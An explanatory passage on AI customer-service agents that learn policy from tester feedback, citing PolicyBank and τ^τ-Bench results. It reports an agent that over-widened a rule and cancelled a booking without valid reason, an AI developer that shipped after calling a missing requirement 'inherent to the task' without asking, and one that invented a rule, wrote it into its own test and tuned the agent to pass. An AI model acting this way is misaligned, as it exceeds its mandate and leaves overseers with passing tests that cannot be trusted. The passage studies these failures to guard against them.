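PolicyBank keeps an entry for each action the agent can take, such as cancelling an insured flight, that lists the conditions for taking it. Before launch, a trusted tester tries out the agent and reports whether it did the right thing. A second language model then reads the conversation and the tester's report, and adds an entry, revises one or changes nothing. The table shows how Gemini 3 Pro did on airline tasks that depended on a policy gap.

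| What the agent had besides the written policy | Passed, average attempt | Passed all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| A person's clarification of the rule | 90% | 87% |

The explanation made most of the difference. Staff who close an escalated case should therefore write a sentence explaining their decision, since the agent learns little from a tick in a "resolved" box. The last column shows a limit of PolicyBank. With explanations, the agent consistently passed only about half of the tasks, compared with nearly all of them when a person wrote the rule. Choi and colleagues reply that editing a policy is easy and that the hard part is finding the faulty clause. This suggests that the agent should propose a revision and a person should write the final rule.

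One revision also made the agent too lenient. The airline's insurance covered cancellations for "health or weather reasons", and the tester's feedback taught the agent that other unforeseen events counted too. The agent widened its entry so much that it then cancelled a booking for a customer with no valid reason. A later test happened to expose the mistake, and the agent narrowed the entry. Real customers might not have exposed it, because people seldom complain about a refund they weren't owed. Each new rule needs tests for cases the agent should still refuse, as well as for the case that prompted it.

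Someone also has to decide what the company wants when its policy is unclear. Choi and colleagues treated the benchmark's answer key as the airline's true policy, so they wrote that a passenger on a delayed flight can get compensation without changing the booking. Cao suggested a sentence for the same clause that would deny compensation in that case. Either sentence would make the agent consistent, but only the airline can say which is right.

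In many companies, only a manager knows the answer. On some τ^τ-Bench tasks, an AI developer had to build an agent from a company's records, while a simulated client knew 20 to 25 requirements missing from those records. The developer could ask the client at any time but seldom did. Builds whose developer never asked scored 0.16 on average, and those with four or more questions scored 0.50. Developers that asked more may also have been more careful in other ways, so the questions may not account for the whole difference. Still, some of the losses were clearly avoidable. One developer searched three times for a memo on a minimum funding amount, declared the gap "inherent to the task" and delivered the agent anyway, although the client would have given the figure, $2,500, if asked.

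Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their test is simpler than real life, because every requirement is either in the records or known to the client. A real manager may answer that nobody has decided what the rule is. The operator then has to make one, and until it does, the agent should keep escalating the question.

### When a guess gets into the documentation

Another τ^τ-Bench developer couldn't find a slide deck that the records mentioned, so it invented the rule the deck should have contained. It wrote the invented rule into its own test and adjusted the agent until it passed. Anyone who looked only at the test results would have seen the agent following a rule correctly.

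A help centre can make the same mistake more slowly. An agent gives a customer advice about a dryer's wall socket, the customer reports that the error code has gone, and the software saves the conversation as a solved case. Another model turns a batch of solved cases into a help article. The agent then cites the article and stops flagging the advice, which passes the grounding check because a page now supports it, even though no engineer has looked at the dryer.

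The customers' reports can make such an article look well founded. Suppose 40% of E4 codes clear when the owner switches the dryer off and on. Moving the plug to another socket also restarts the dryer, so about 40 of every 100 owners who try it will report that it worked, even if the socket made no difference. An engineer could test this by asking another 100 owners to restart the dryer without moving the plug. If that also works for about 40 of them, the manual should recommend a restart and leave out the socket.

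An operator can prevent most of this by storing the agent's suggestions separately from the documentation, outside the material the agent searches when it answers customers. A suggestion should enter the documentation only after a named person has approved it on evidence other than the agent's own conversations. A repair needs an engineer's test on the right model, and a commitment needs a decision by whoever would have to pay for it. The new page should also state which products and symptoms it covers, so that the agent doesn't give the TD40's new step to someone with a TD30.
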